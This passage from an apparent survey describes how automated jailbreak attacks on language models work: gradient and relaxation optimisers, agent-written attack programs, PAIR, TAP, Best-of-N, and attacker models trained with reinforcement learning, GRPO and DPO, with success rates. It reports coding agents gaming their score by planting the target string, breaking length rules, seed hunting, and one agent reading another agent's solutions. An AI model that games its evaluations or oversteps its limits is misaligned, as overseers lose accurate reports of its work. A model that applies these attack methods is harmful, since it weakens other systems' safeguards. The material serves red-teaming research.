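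A prompt can contain only whole tokens, so the attacker has to round each mixture to a real token, which may raise the loss sharply. Suppose the example vocabulary also includes "platform" at (0, 3) and "kettle" at (4, 3). An even mixture of the two gives (2, 3), where the loss is zero. Rounding to either word raises the loss to 4, which is higher than the loss for "juice", a word GCG could have tested directly. Choosing the word nearest to the mixture would find "juice" here, but only because the loss in this example depends solely on distance. In a real model, the nearest token can have a very different effect, and rounding one position also changes which tokens work at the others.

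Early relaxation methods often failed for this reason. Zou and colleagues tested two of them, PEZ and GBDA, with sixteen parallel searches for each target string. Neither method made Vicuna or Llama 2 output any of the target strings exactly.

Later methods keep the mixtures closer to real tokens throughout the search. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Geisler and colleagues used as the second optimiser for their REINFORCE objective, makes two corrections to the weights after each step, as Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024) describe in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*. One correction restores a valid mixture, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1. The other limits the entropy of the mixture, which concentrates the weight on fewer tokens.

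Chacko and colleagues' method optimises the embeddings directly, without weights. It adds a penalty for distance from the average embedding, because most real tokens lie close to that average, and then rounds each position to the nearest token. On Llama 2, it succeeded in 31.5% of 200 cases, compared with 10% for GCG and 7% for PGD. They report that it ran about a hundred times faster than GCG.

That result warrants some caution, since GCG's 10% is far below the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported for the same model, though the requests and judges differed. In the random-string comparison, the regularised method had an average loss of 16.5, the second worst of the existing optimisers. The method may be good enough to produce an agreeable opening, which many different suffixes could elicit, but not to force an exact string.

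Adaptive dense-to-sparse optimisation (ADC) reduces the rounding problem gradually by letting each position mix fewer tokens as the attack gets closer to success. The limit is 2 to the power of the number of target tokens the model predicts wrongly, taken as a running average. It is 1,024 tokens when ten are wrong, 8 when three are wrong, and 1 when none are, which leaves almost nothing to round. ADC normally runs sixteen searches in parallel, rounds each candidate suffix at every step, and keeps the best real suffix found so far.

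By 2026, relaxation methods had caught up with GCG on average but were less consistent. Over the five models in the random-string comparison, GCG, PGD and ADC had average losses between 4.4 and 4.5. ADC reached a lower loss than GCG on the smallest model, Gemma 2 (0.27 versus 1.78), but it did much worse than GCG on Llama 2.

### Coding agents that rewrite the optimiser

Researchers developed each of these methods by coding an idea and comparing it with earlier methods. *Claudini* automated this process with coding agents. The researchers gave the agent the code and results of 33 published optimisers, and a script to score new ones. In each cycle, the agent read the earlier results, proposed a change, coded it, ran it and studied the outcome. It did not write any attack text itself. Most of the work used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

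The main run had 100 experiments with five random target strings. The researchers moved the agent from Qwen 2.5 to Llama 2 and then to Gemma when progress stalled, to encourage algorithms that work on more than one model. Each attack had a fixed budget of 10¹⁷ floating-point operations, counting both forward and backward passes. For a model with seven billion parameters and short inputs, that allows about 285,000 evaluations, slightly more than a standard GCG run. Because the budget counts operations rather than steps, an algorithm doesn't gain an advantage simply by doing more work per step. The researchers also removed parts designed only for jailbreaks, such as penalties for refusal, which may have put some older methods at a disadvantage.

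Published methods often run with untuned settings, so an agent could beat them just by tuning those settings. To test this, the researchers used Optuna, a standard tool that tries out settings and uses the results to choose the next ones. They ran 100 Optuna trials on Qwen for each of the 25 best methods, and the lowest training loss was 1.41. The agent beat that in its sixth experiment, and its 82nd version reached 0.12.

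The advantage was smaller on target strings that neither the agent nor Optuna had used, and it varied by model. The agent and Optuna had not used Gemma 2 or Llama 3 either.

| Average loss on new random strings | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
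| I-GCG, tuned with Optuna | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

Across all five models, the agent's average loss was about a quarter lower than that of the best tuned method. The gain was largest on Qwen, but the agent's algorithm did worse than plain GCG on Llama 2. The comparison somewhat favours the agent, because Optuna tuned its methods on Qwen alone while the agent had worked with three of the five models.

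The prompt injection test targeted Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model adversarially trained against such attacks. The researchers took 50 harmless instructions and planted an injection with a 20-token suffix in the text that came with each one. Each attack had a budget of 10¹⁸ operations. The agent's algorithm reached an ASR of 100%, compared with 82% for the best method tuned with Optuna. The agent had never worked on this model or on prompt injection. On a smaller version with eight billion parameters, its algorithm reached 84%.

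This is strong evidence that the improvement isn't limited to random strings, but the attack had advantages that an outsider might lack. It needed the model's gradients and fed its tokens directly to the model. Saving some of the suffixes as text and tokenizing them again would produce different tokens, so the success rate could be lower for text planted in a real document.

### What the agents contributed

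The best algorithm from the main run combines existing ideas. It starts from ADC and adds a milder form of I-GCG's change to the gradient. It also sums the losses of the parallel searches instead of averaging them, which has the same effect as a larger step size. The agent reached this combination after trying several others, then tuned the settings over 46 more versions. A separate run with another model, Kimi K2.6, arrived at the same combination and did about equally well. It succeeded in every case on Meta-SecAlign-70B and in 92% of cases on the smaller version.

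To test how much the agents relied on the library of published methods, the researchers repeated the experiment with only GCG as a starting point. The agents could still use the internet. Without the full library, the best training loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12 for Opus and from 1.06 to 6.03 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus found probe sampling online and downloaded a small Qwen model to use with it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

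Some agents also lowered the score without improving the search. Only GPT-5.5 found the shortcut for random strings, which was to put the target string into the starting suffix. It did so within eight attempts. The resulting method had the lowest loss of any method on new random strings, 0.04, but did worse on Meta-SecAlign than the best method tuned with Optuna. After the researchers told the agent to stop using the shortcut, its best version succeeded in 92% of cases on the 70-billion-parameter model.

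In another run, an agent that had run out of real improvements made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds and started new attacks from its best earlier suffix. The training loss fell sharply, but performance on new targets did not improve. GPT-5.5 also found that a Claude agent was using the same graphics processors, looked at that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point. Several of these tricks would have looked like progress without the tests on new targets and the human supervision.

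The researchers think most of the gains came from recombining and tuning published methods, and they saw no fundamentally new algorithm. The few new ideas were mainly ways to help a search that had stopped improving, such as replacing random tokens. The versions with these ideas did not beat version 82 on the random strings. The researchers think their set-up may be partly responsible, because an agent had to run a whole attack to test any idea, while a person can examine smaller steps. They therefore regard the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

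The comparison with Optuna also raises doubts about how much progress the published methods represent. Tuning alone reduced plain GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, almost matching the 3.23 that its best descendant reached without tuning. A new optimiser that beats untuned GCG may therefore just have better settings, and the researchers urge anyone who proposes one to compare it with tuned versions of older methods.

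## Searching without gradients

An attacker without the target model's weights can't use gradients to shortlist promising changes, so it needs another source of candidates. It can change tokens at random, recombine prompts that already do fairly well, or have a second language model write the next version. It also needs a way to measure progress when an attempt fails.

### Random search on output probabilities

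In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) put each request in a handwritten template, added a 25-token suffix and improved the suffix by random search. In each step, the program replaces a few neighbouring tokens at a random position, queries the target model and reads the log-probability that the reply begins with a chosen word, usually "Sure". It keeps the change if the log-probability has risen and otherwise returns to the previous suffix.

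Suppose the railway tester wants a reply that begins with "pineapple", and the current suffix gives that word a log-probability of −11.5, or a probability of about 0.00001. The program discards a change that lowers the log-probability to −11.9 and keeps one that raises it to −10.8, which doubles the probability. A search could take up to 10,000 steps and restart up to ten times, though one run was usually enough.

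The method needs only one probability per query, that of the token "Sure". OpenAI's interface showed only the 20 most likely tokens, but the template could usually bring "Sure" into that list.

The search stalled when it started from a poor suffix. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the template alone succeeded on none of 50 requests. Adding random search raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 50%, and starting each search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request raised it to 100%.

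Much of the attack's strength also came from its handwritten template. On GPT-4o, the standard template failed completely, and adding random search barely helped. A template rewritten for GPT-4o succeeded on 72% of requests without search, and on all of them with search and a good starting suffix.

Noise also weakened the search. When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, the log-probabilities varied, even with the settings meant to prevent this. A small rise could therefore be due to chance rather than the new tokens. Anthropic's interface returned no probabilities, so the researchers could not run random search on Claude and used other methods, including transfer from GPT-4.

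### Genetic search

A genetic algorithm works on a population of prompts instead of a single suffix. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts with one handwritten jailbreak and uses a language model to rewrite it many times to create the population. Each prompt's fitness is its token-forcing loss with the sign reversed. The fittest prompts pass unchanged into the next round. The program draws parents for the remaining places at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(fitness). If three prompts have fitness −1, −2 and −4, their chances in each draw are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%.

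Pairs of parent prompts then exchange sentences (crossover), and a language model rewords some of the results (mutation). The new prompts replace the old population, and the cycle repeats until the target's reply contains no common refusal phrase or the budget runs out.

This simple version's loss stopped falling. It exchanged whole sentences without changing the words inside them, so it missed many possible improvements. AutoDAN's full version also scores individual words. A word's score is the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, averaged with its score from the previous round. For example, if "fruit" appears in two prompts with fitness −1 and −2, and its previous score was −2.5, its new score is −2. High-scoring words then replace near-synonyms in other prompts. With this addition, the loss kept falling.

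AutoDAN doesn't need gradients, but it needs the probability that the model assigns to the whole of a chosen opening for its reply, which a text-only interface doesn't provide. It also depends on a known jailbreak, and Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the population of prompts close to it, so the method mostly finds variations on that attack.

### Rewriting by a second model

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) works with text alone. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, gave an attacker model a goal, a general approach such as role-play, and a few examples. The attacker proposes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores whether the attempt succeeded. If it failed, the attacker gets the prompt, the reply and the score, writes a short assessment, and tries again. The attacker's weights stay fixed, so it can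 learn only from its conversation history. The target sees each prompt without that history.

A written refusal can give an attacker more information than a probability. If the railway assistant answers "I can only discuss train travel", the attacker might next ask what passengers can buy from the buffet car, which stays on the permitted topic and gives the assistant a reason to mention pineapple.

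For each request, Chao and colleagues ran PAIR in 30 separate conversations of up to three attempts each, for a maximum of 90 queries. PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests to Vicuna, with an average of ten queries per success. The gradient method GCG succeeded on 56%, with about 256,000 queries per request. PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4, but on 4% for Llama 2 and 0% for Claude 2.1, the two models with the most thorough safety training in that group.

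The choice of attacker model can also limit the attack's success. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna with Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker, but on only 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's own safety training interfered, and that getting the model to follow the required format was harder.

### Branching and pruning

PAIR follows each line of attack without comparing it with the others. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended it into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which repeats four steps:

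1. The attacker model writes several variations of each surviving prompt.
2. An evaluator model removes variations that have drifted away from the original goal.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores the replies from 0 to 10.
4. If no reply gets a 10, the highest-scoring prompts survive to the next round.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each stage. Mehrotra and colleagues generated four variations of each prompt, kept at most ten prompts after each round, and ran up to ten rounds. Starting from one prompt, the attacker can write 4 variations in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight, or 340 in all. The search usually ends much sooner because it stops at the first success.

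On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. On GPT-4o, it raised the ASR from 78% to 94% with 60% fewer queries. Branching accounted for much of the success. When the attacker wrote only one variation per round, the ASR on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Pruning mainly saved queries. Without it, the ASR stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method's, but TAP needed nearly twice as many queries.

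TAP needs only text from the target, but it depends on the evaluator to give useful scores to failed attempts. If every reply is a flat refusal, all the prompts get the same low score, so the evaluator can't choose between them. This may help explain why TAP did badly on thoroughly trained models. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of 4% for its ASR on Llama 2.

### Best-of-N sampling

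Best-of-N sampling uses no feedback from failed attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to the characters in a request, sent it to the target and had a judge check the reply. They repeated this until an attempt succeeded or they reached 10,000 attempts. On 159 requests, the attack success rate was 89% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models. The rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.6% when they sent each request once, unaltered.

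After 500 attempts, randomly changing the request gave an attack success rate between 3.5 and 22 times as high as repeating it unaltered, depending on the model. However, the successful prompts were unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again, the prompts worked between 15% and 46% of the time on average, depending on the model.

Even unlikely successes add up: with an independent 1% chance per attempt, 500 attempts succeed at least once 99.3% of the time. But requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half the requests have a 1% chance per attempt and the other half have a 0.01% chance:

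| Attempts per request | ASR on easier half | ASR on harder half | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.0% | 32.2% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 4.9% | 52.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 9.5% | 54.8% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63.2% | 81.6% |

The second 500 attempts raise the ASR by less than three percentage points, because nearly all the easier requests have already succeeded. A tester who applied the average chance per attempt, 0.505%, to every request would predict an ASR of 92% after 500 attempts instead of 52%. A flattening curve doesn't show that the remaining requests are safe, since in this example more of the harder half succeed as attempts continue.

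Real requests do differ in this way. Hughes and colleagues ranked them by how many attempts each took to jailbreak, and requests that were hard on one model were usually hard on another. The rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8.

They also fitted a power law to the results, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants chosen to fit each model. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final ASRs.

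*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the ASR follows a clean power law. Averaging over requests with many different success rates can produce a curve that looks like a power law, even though each request follows the simple formula for independent attempts. Other researchers had reported that the curve changes to exponential growth at large N. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this to the limited number of requests in the test sets. Once only the hardest request in a finite set is left, the curve depends on that request's success rate alone. Forecasts far beyond the measured range are therefore risky.

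Testers don't have to repeat the experiment for every budget. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses an exact formula: if k of M stored attempts succeeded, a random selection of n of them contains at least one success with probability

1 − C(M − k, n) / C(M, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes among ten attempts and a budget of three, this gives 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

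This number describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts differ. If the target always gives the same reply to the same prompt, sending it 500 times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* therefore recommends reporting the number of distinct replies divided by the number of attempts. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1 in its main experiments.

### Refining an attack or starting again

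An attacker with 90 queries can make 90 unrelated attempts, revise one attack 89 times, or split them among several shorter sequences of revisions. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR was most likely to succeed on the first or second query of a conversation, and that further revisions helped less and less. In conversations of more than 50 attempts, performance dropped because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. The researchers therefore preferred many short conversations.

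An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a first attempt has a 2% chance of success, the first revision 3%, the second 4%, and every later revision only 0.5% because the attacker has run out of ideas. If these chances are independent, the same 90 queries give very different results:

- Ninety fresh attempts succeed 84% of the time.
- Thirty conversations of three attempts succeed 94% of the time.
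- One conversation of 90 attempts succeeds 41% of the time.

The best length depends on how long the attacker can keep making useful revisions. PAIR's attackers were models from 2023. The prompted attacker in OpenAI's 2026 GPT-Red experiment did better working in sequence, possibly because newer models are better at learning from a long record of failures. But the two experiments also differed in targets and tasks, so comparing them can't confirm that explanation.

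Feedback can also help an attacker that doesn't rewrite prompts. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) used bandit algorithms, which try several options and gradually favour those that work, to choose from a library of known jailbreak prompts. When the library contained only its ten weakest prompts, three of these algorithms reached an attack success rate of about 50% across 15 target models, compared with about 20% for random choice.

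Attacks that use the same number of queries can require different amounts of computation. Each PAIR revision requires a second model to read the conversation and write a new prompt, while Best-of-N can change a few characters with almost no computation.

### Prompt optimisers built for other tasks

Developers already use automatic tools to improve prompts for ordinary tasks, such as answering questions accurately. These tools propose a prompt, score the model's answers and revise the prompt, so using them for attacks requires little more than changing the score. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) tried this with three optimisers from DSPy, an open-source framework. GPT-5.1 rated the danger of each reply from 0 to 1, and the optimisers searched for a system prompt that raised the average rating over 150 questions from two safety benchmarks.

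| Mean danger score | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| GEPA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| SIMBA | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.77 |

SIMBA did best on every model, with at most four rounds of revision. Shamsi and colleagues rank GEPA second overall, but MIPROv2 beat it on both open models, Qwen and Llama. Scores are average ratings, so a score of 0.79 doesn't mean 79% of attacks succeeded.

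The attack changes the developer's system prompt, which an ordinary chat user can't edit. The results therefore apply best to open models and to developers with direct access to a model. They don't show that the same optimisers would succeed by rewriting a user's message. As in the REINFORCE experiments, one judge both guided the search and measured the result, and the researchers checked only 25 of its ratings by hand.

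### Searching over attack programs

All the methods above keep the search procedure fixed and change only the prompts. AutoRISE lets a coding agent rewrite the procedure, much as the *Claudini* agents rewrote gradient optimisers. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) at Microsoft gave Claude Opus 4.6 a program that generates attacks using nine known techniques. In each cycle, the agent studies earlier results, forms a hypothesis about why attacks worked or failed, and edits the program. A separate test script, which the agent can't edit, then runs the program for five minutes. The system keeps the edit if the score improves and otherwise restores the previous version.

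Three judge models from different companies decide by majority whether each attempt succeeded. The share of successful attempts makes up 60% of the score. The other 40% is split equally among the variety of the prompts, their novelty, the range of harm categories and the number of targets with at least one success. The agent also sees the results for each technique and target, along with the judges' reasons.

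To test whether letting the agent rewrite the program helped, the researchers ran three versions of the agent for 30 cycles against GPT-4.1. Over the last 13 cycles, an average of 46% of attempts succeeded when the agent could adjust only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new prompt templates, and 79% when it could change the whole program. In their best cycles, the second and third versions reached 83% and 85%. Being able to change the whole program therefore mainly helped the agent maintain a high success rate, at least against this one target.

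The researchers then ran AutoRISE against four models and selected 200 of the successful prompts as a fixed test set. On five models that the agent had not attacked, these prompts succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 23.0% for the strongest existing set, a lead of 17.0 percentage points. The lead was uneven:

| Share of prompts that succeeded | GPT-4.1-mini | Phi-4-mini | Kimi K2.5 | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 |
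|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest existing set | 37.0% | 41.6% | 24.6% | 10.6% | 1.2% |
| AutoRISE | 88.0% | 65.0% | 23.0% | 21.0% | 3.0% |

GPT-4.1-mini is closely related to GPT-4.1, one of the models the agent had practised on. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the lead falls to 8.5 points.

A second run targeted two models with stronger safety training, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The original techniques stalled at a 1–2% success rate, and the agent made progress only after developing new kinds of attack. The resulting prompts succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini, compared with 1.4% and 11.0% for the best existing prompt sets. The two runs together cost $116.

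Gautam and colleagues sent the existing prompts to every model without adapting them to the target. Their results show that AutoRISE can produce a stronger fixed set of prompts, but not that it would beat PAIR or TAP if those methods had the same budget to refine their attacks on each target.

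## Training a model to write attacks

PAIR and TAP keep the attacker model's weights fixed, so nothing learned from one request carries over to the next. Gradient searches also start over for each request, unless the tester wants a single universal suffix. Training the attacker instead updates its weights based on its successes and failures across many requests. It can then attack a new request as fast as it generates any other text.

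*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) calls this amortised optimisation, because the time spent on training is spread over many later attacks. The attacker model took about 16 hours to train on two data-centre graphics cards and then wrote each suffix in one or two seconds, while the searches it was compared with took at least 20 minutes per suffix. Leaving aside differences in hardware, training takes less total time than searching once a tester needs more than about 50 suffixes.

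### Reward minus divergence

An attacker model gives every possible prompt x a probability π(x). Training looks for weights that maximise

J = E[R(x)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

R(x) is the reward, usually a judge's score for the target's reply to x, and E is the average over prompts that the attacker writes. π₀ is the attacker before training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the attacker's prompts. It is zero if training has not changed the attacker, and it grows as the attacker concentrates on prompts that π₀ would rarely have written. The constant β sets how much the reward must rise to offset a given increase in KL.

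Without the second term, the best possible attacker would write its highest-scoring prompt every time. It might also drift away from ordinary language if the judge gave high scores to replies to gibberish. With the second term, the best attacker is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(R(x)/β)

Suppose the railway tester wants the assistant to mention pineapple, and the untrained attacker asks equally often about the buffet car, a fruit stall at the station and the children's menu. The reward for each question is its chance of success:

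| Question | Reward | Untrained | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet car | 0.9 | 33% | 47% | 88% | 100% |
| Fruit stall | 0.8 | 33% | 39% | 12% | 0% |
| Children's menu | 0.3 | 33% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Average reward | | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Removing the last of the penalty raises the average reward by only 0.01, but the attacker stops asking about the fruit stall, even though that question works almost as well as the one about the buffet car. But the penalty can't add variety. If the untrained attacker never asks about the fruit stall, π₀ is zero for that question, and so is π*.

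### Perez and colleagues' four attackers

Perez and colleagues used an objective of this kind in their 2022 experiment. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) calls that experiment a seminal work on reinforcement learning for automated red-teaming, and adds exploration methods to make the attacks more varied.

Perez and colleagues compared four attackers, all based on DeepMind's Gopher model. The first had no extra training, and its half a million questions drew the 18,000 offensive replies, a success rate of 3.7%. The second was shown five of those questions in its prompt, chosen with a strong preference for ones that had worked. If the classifier gave one question's reply a 90% chance of being offensive and another's 50%, the first question was about 55 times as likely to be chosen. The third had one round of ordinary fine-tuning on the successful questions. It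 did about as well as the second, but its questions were less varied.

The fourth attacker started from the third and was trained further with reinforcement learning. Its reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.99, so the attacker gained most from replies that the classifier rated almost certainly offensive. An attacker output without a question mark scored −3.

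The researchers gave the divergence a weight of α and the reward a weight of 1 − α, which makes β equal to α/(1 − α). With α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human adversaries. With α at 0.3, more than 40% of the replies were offensive, but the attacker mostly repeated one kind of successful question, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

### Two attackers trained on successful suffixes

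A model can also learn to write attacks by imitating ones that another method has found. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) trained a model on suffixes from GCG searches, including those that GCG had tested and discarded, many of which worked. On 30 requests to Llama 2, the lowest-loss suffix worked for 20% of requests, but 77% had at least one working suffix among all those tested. Those requests had about 12,000 working suffixes each.

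Liao and Sun collected working suffixes for 318 requests and fine-tuned a language model to write a suffix when given a request. With 200 suffixes for each of 100 new requests, the model reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% on Llama 2 and took about four seconds per request. A single universal suffix from GCG reached 39%, but trying 257 universal suffixes from one GCG run raised the ASR to 94%, so the number of attempts explains most of the difference. At the speed Liao and Sun report for GCG, the searches that produced the training data would take more than 500 hours.

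AmpleGCG reached a 99% success rate on GPT-3.5 but at most 12% on GPT-4, and it does poorly on newer models. In a 2026 comparison with a strict threshold for harm, *All you need to break LLMs* found that 512 of AmpleGCG's suffixes succeeded on 23% of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B, 2% to Llama 3 8B and none to three models with extra defences. AmpleGCG learned from suffixes that worked on older models, and it doesn't adjust to a new target's replies.

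AdvPrompter, the attacker from Paulus and colleagues, produces its own training examples by alternating between two steps:

1. For each request, build a suffix one token at a time. The attacker proposes 48 possible next tokens, and the program scores each with the token-forcing loss plus a penalty for unnatural text. It keeps four partial suffixes, favouring those with low scores, and continues to a maximum of 30 tokens.
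2. Fine-tune the attacker on the best suffixes found so far, which improves its proposals in the next round.

The first step needs the target's output scores but not its gradients. The penalty for unnatural text uses the untrained attacker's probabilities, so it also discourages prompts that the untrained attacker would rarely write.

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvPrompter on new requests with ten attempts each, and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. It succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna 7B and 96% to Mistral 7B, compared with 83% and 99% for universal GCG suffixes. On Llama 2, it succeeded on only 8%. When the researchers first trained it on suffixes built against Vicuna 13B, a much easier target, its success rate on Llama 2 rose to 46%. A stricter judge lowered the success rates by 10–15% without changing the ranking of the methods.

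They also tried reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm, and left it out of the main comparison because it performed poorly.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

Reinforcement learning has to decide whether a reward is good or bad for the request in question. A score of 0.3 may be excellent on a hard request and poor on an easy one. Perez and colleagues used an actor-critic method, in which part of the system learns to predict the reward for comparison. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training models in mathematics, instead samples several outputs for the same input and compares them with each other. The advantage of output i is

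Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r stands for the rewards in the group. Training then makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. It limits how far one update can go and usually includes a divergence penalty.

For example, the attacker writes four prompts for the same goal and only the last one works, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58, and the success has (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73. If all four prompts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the four queries.

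This makes strong targets hard to learn against. If each prompt independently succeeds with probability p, a group of four provides a signal only when it contains both successes and failures, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴ − p⁴. That is 68% when p is 25%, 3.9% when p is 1%, and 0.4% when p is 0.1%. Larger groups help but need more queries. With 64 prompts per group and p at 1%, 47% of groups provide a signal.

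A judge that gives partial scores can provide a signal before any attack fully succeeds. Rewards of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 give advantages of −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the 0.3 count almost as much as the full success in the earlier example. If the 0.3 was a judging error, the attacker learns from it just as strongly. Training on an easier target first, as with AdvPrompter, is another way to get early successes.

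### NVIDIA's general-purpose attacker

Every reward described so far depends on a classifier or judge that already recognises the failure. Content-safety classifiers can detect insults and threats, but a tester may want to check for a failure they don't cover, such as a coding assistant importing software packages that don't exist. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained at NVIDIA that takes any goal in plain language and needs no ready-made evaluator for it.

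For each goal, a large model, Qwen3-235B, writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request, and five yes/no questions to check whether a reply achieves the goal. Combining the examples and disguises gives 36,220 training inputs. The attacker, the much smaller Qwen3-8B, writes an attack for each input. The target model replies, and a judge model uses the five questions to decide whether the attack worked.

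GRPO then trains the attacker with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and −0.2 for an output in the wrong format. The negative reward gives some signal even when no attack works. If one output in a group of four has the wrong format and the other three fail, the badly formatted output gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each. This teaches the attacker to follow the format, but not which attacks are better.

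On the goals used in training, 85% of the trained attacker's prompts succeeded, compared with 34% for the untrained model given the same detailed instructions. On new goals, training raised the success rate from 20.9% to 29.4%. Padmakumar and colleagues chose this version of the attacker for its results on the training goals. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on new goals. For some new goals, success peaked before training ended, which suggests that the attacker was starting to specialise in the training goals.

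The gain on new goals is smaller but more convincing, because the researchers measured it with garak, an open-source testing tool whose detectors the attacker had not trained against. But most of these detectors are simple rules. The one for malicious software only checks whether the reply contains code, and it misses code in some programming languages. For some goals, every attacker scored zero because the generated instructions had strayed from what the detector checks for.

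In earlier experiments, the researchers used a detector directly as the reward for a single goal. The attacker learned to copy an example from its instructions, or to ask vaguely for a script, which was enough to trigger the code detector. They found little of this behaviour after switching to many goals and generated questions. Even so, the successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. The experiments covered only one attacker model, and no human checked the success rates.

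### Indirect Harmfulness Optimization

GRPO needs fresh replies from the target throughout training. In *All you need to break LLMs*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues avoid this with Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which collects a large batch of scored attacks and learns from it repeatedly before collecting more.

The attacker is LLaDA, a diffusion language model. LLaDA starts with a row of blanks and fills them in using the text on both sides, whereas most language models write from left to right. IHO gives it the request and 32 blanks, with no handwritten instructions about how to attack. The untrained version of this attack is called inpainting.

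Each training cycle has four steps:

1. The attacker writes 15,360 prompts for 60 requests, an average of 256 each.
2. The target answers them, and the judge StrongREJECT scores each reply from 0 to 1 for harm.
3. For each request, the program takes the best 3% of prompts, or about eight, and drops any with a score below 0.35. It pairs each remaining prompt with one of the worst.
4. The attacker trains on these pairs until its average score stops improving, and the next cycle begins.

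The threshold of 0.35 is well below the 0.8 that counts as a success in the final test, so the attacker can learn from partial successes. A request with no reply above 0.35 contributes no pairs, but the attacker can still improve on other requests and try that request again in the next cycle. Six cycles use about 92,000 target replies, not counting those used to measure progress.

The training method in step 4 is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It follows from the formula for the best attacker, which can be rearranged to give the reward as β × log(π(x)/π₀(x)) plus a constant. In the railway example with β at 0.5, the buffet question rose from 33.3% to 47.2% and the fruit-stall question to 38.6%. The formula gives 0.17 for the first and 0.07 for the second, and the difference of 0.1 matches the difference between their rewards. DPO treats this quantity as an implied reward and trains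 the attacker to give the better prompt in each pair, p⁺, a higher value than the worse one, p⁻:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(p⁺)/π₀(p⁺)) − log(π(p⁻)/π₀(p⁻))])

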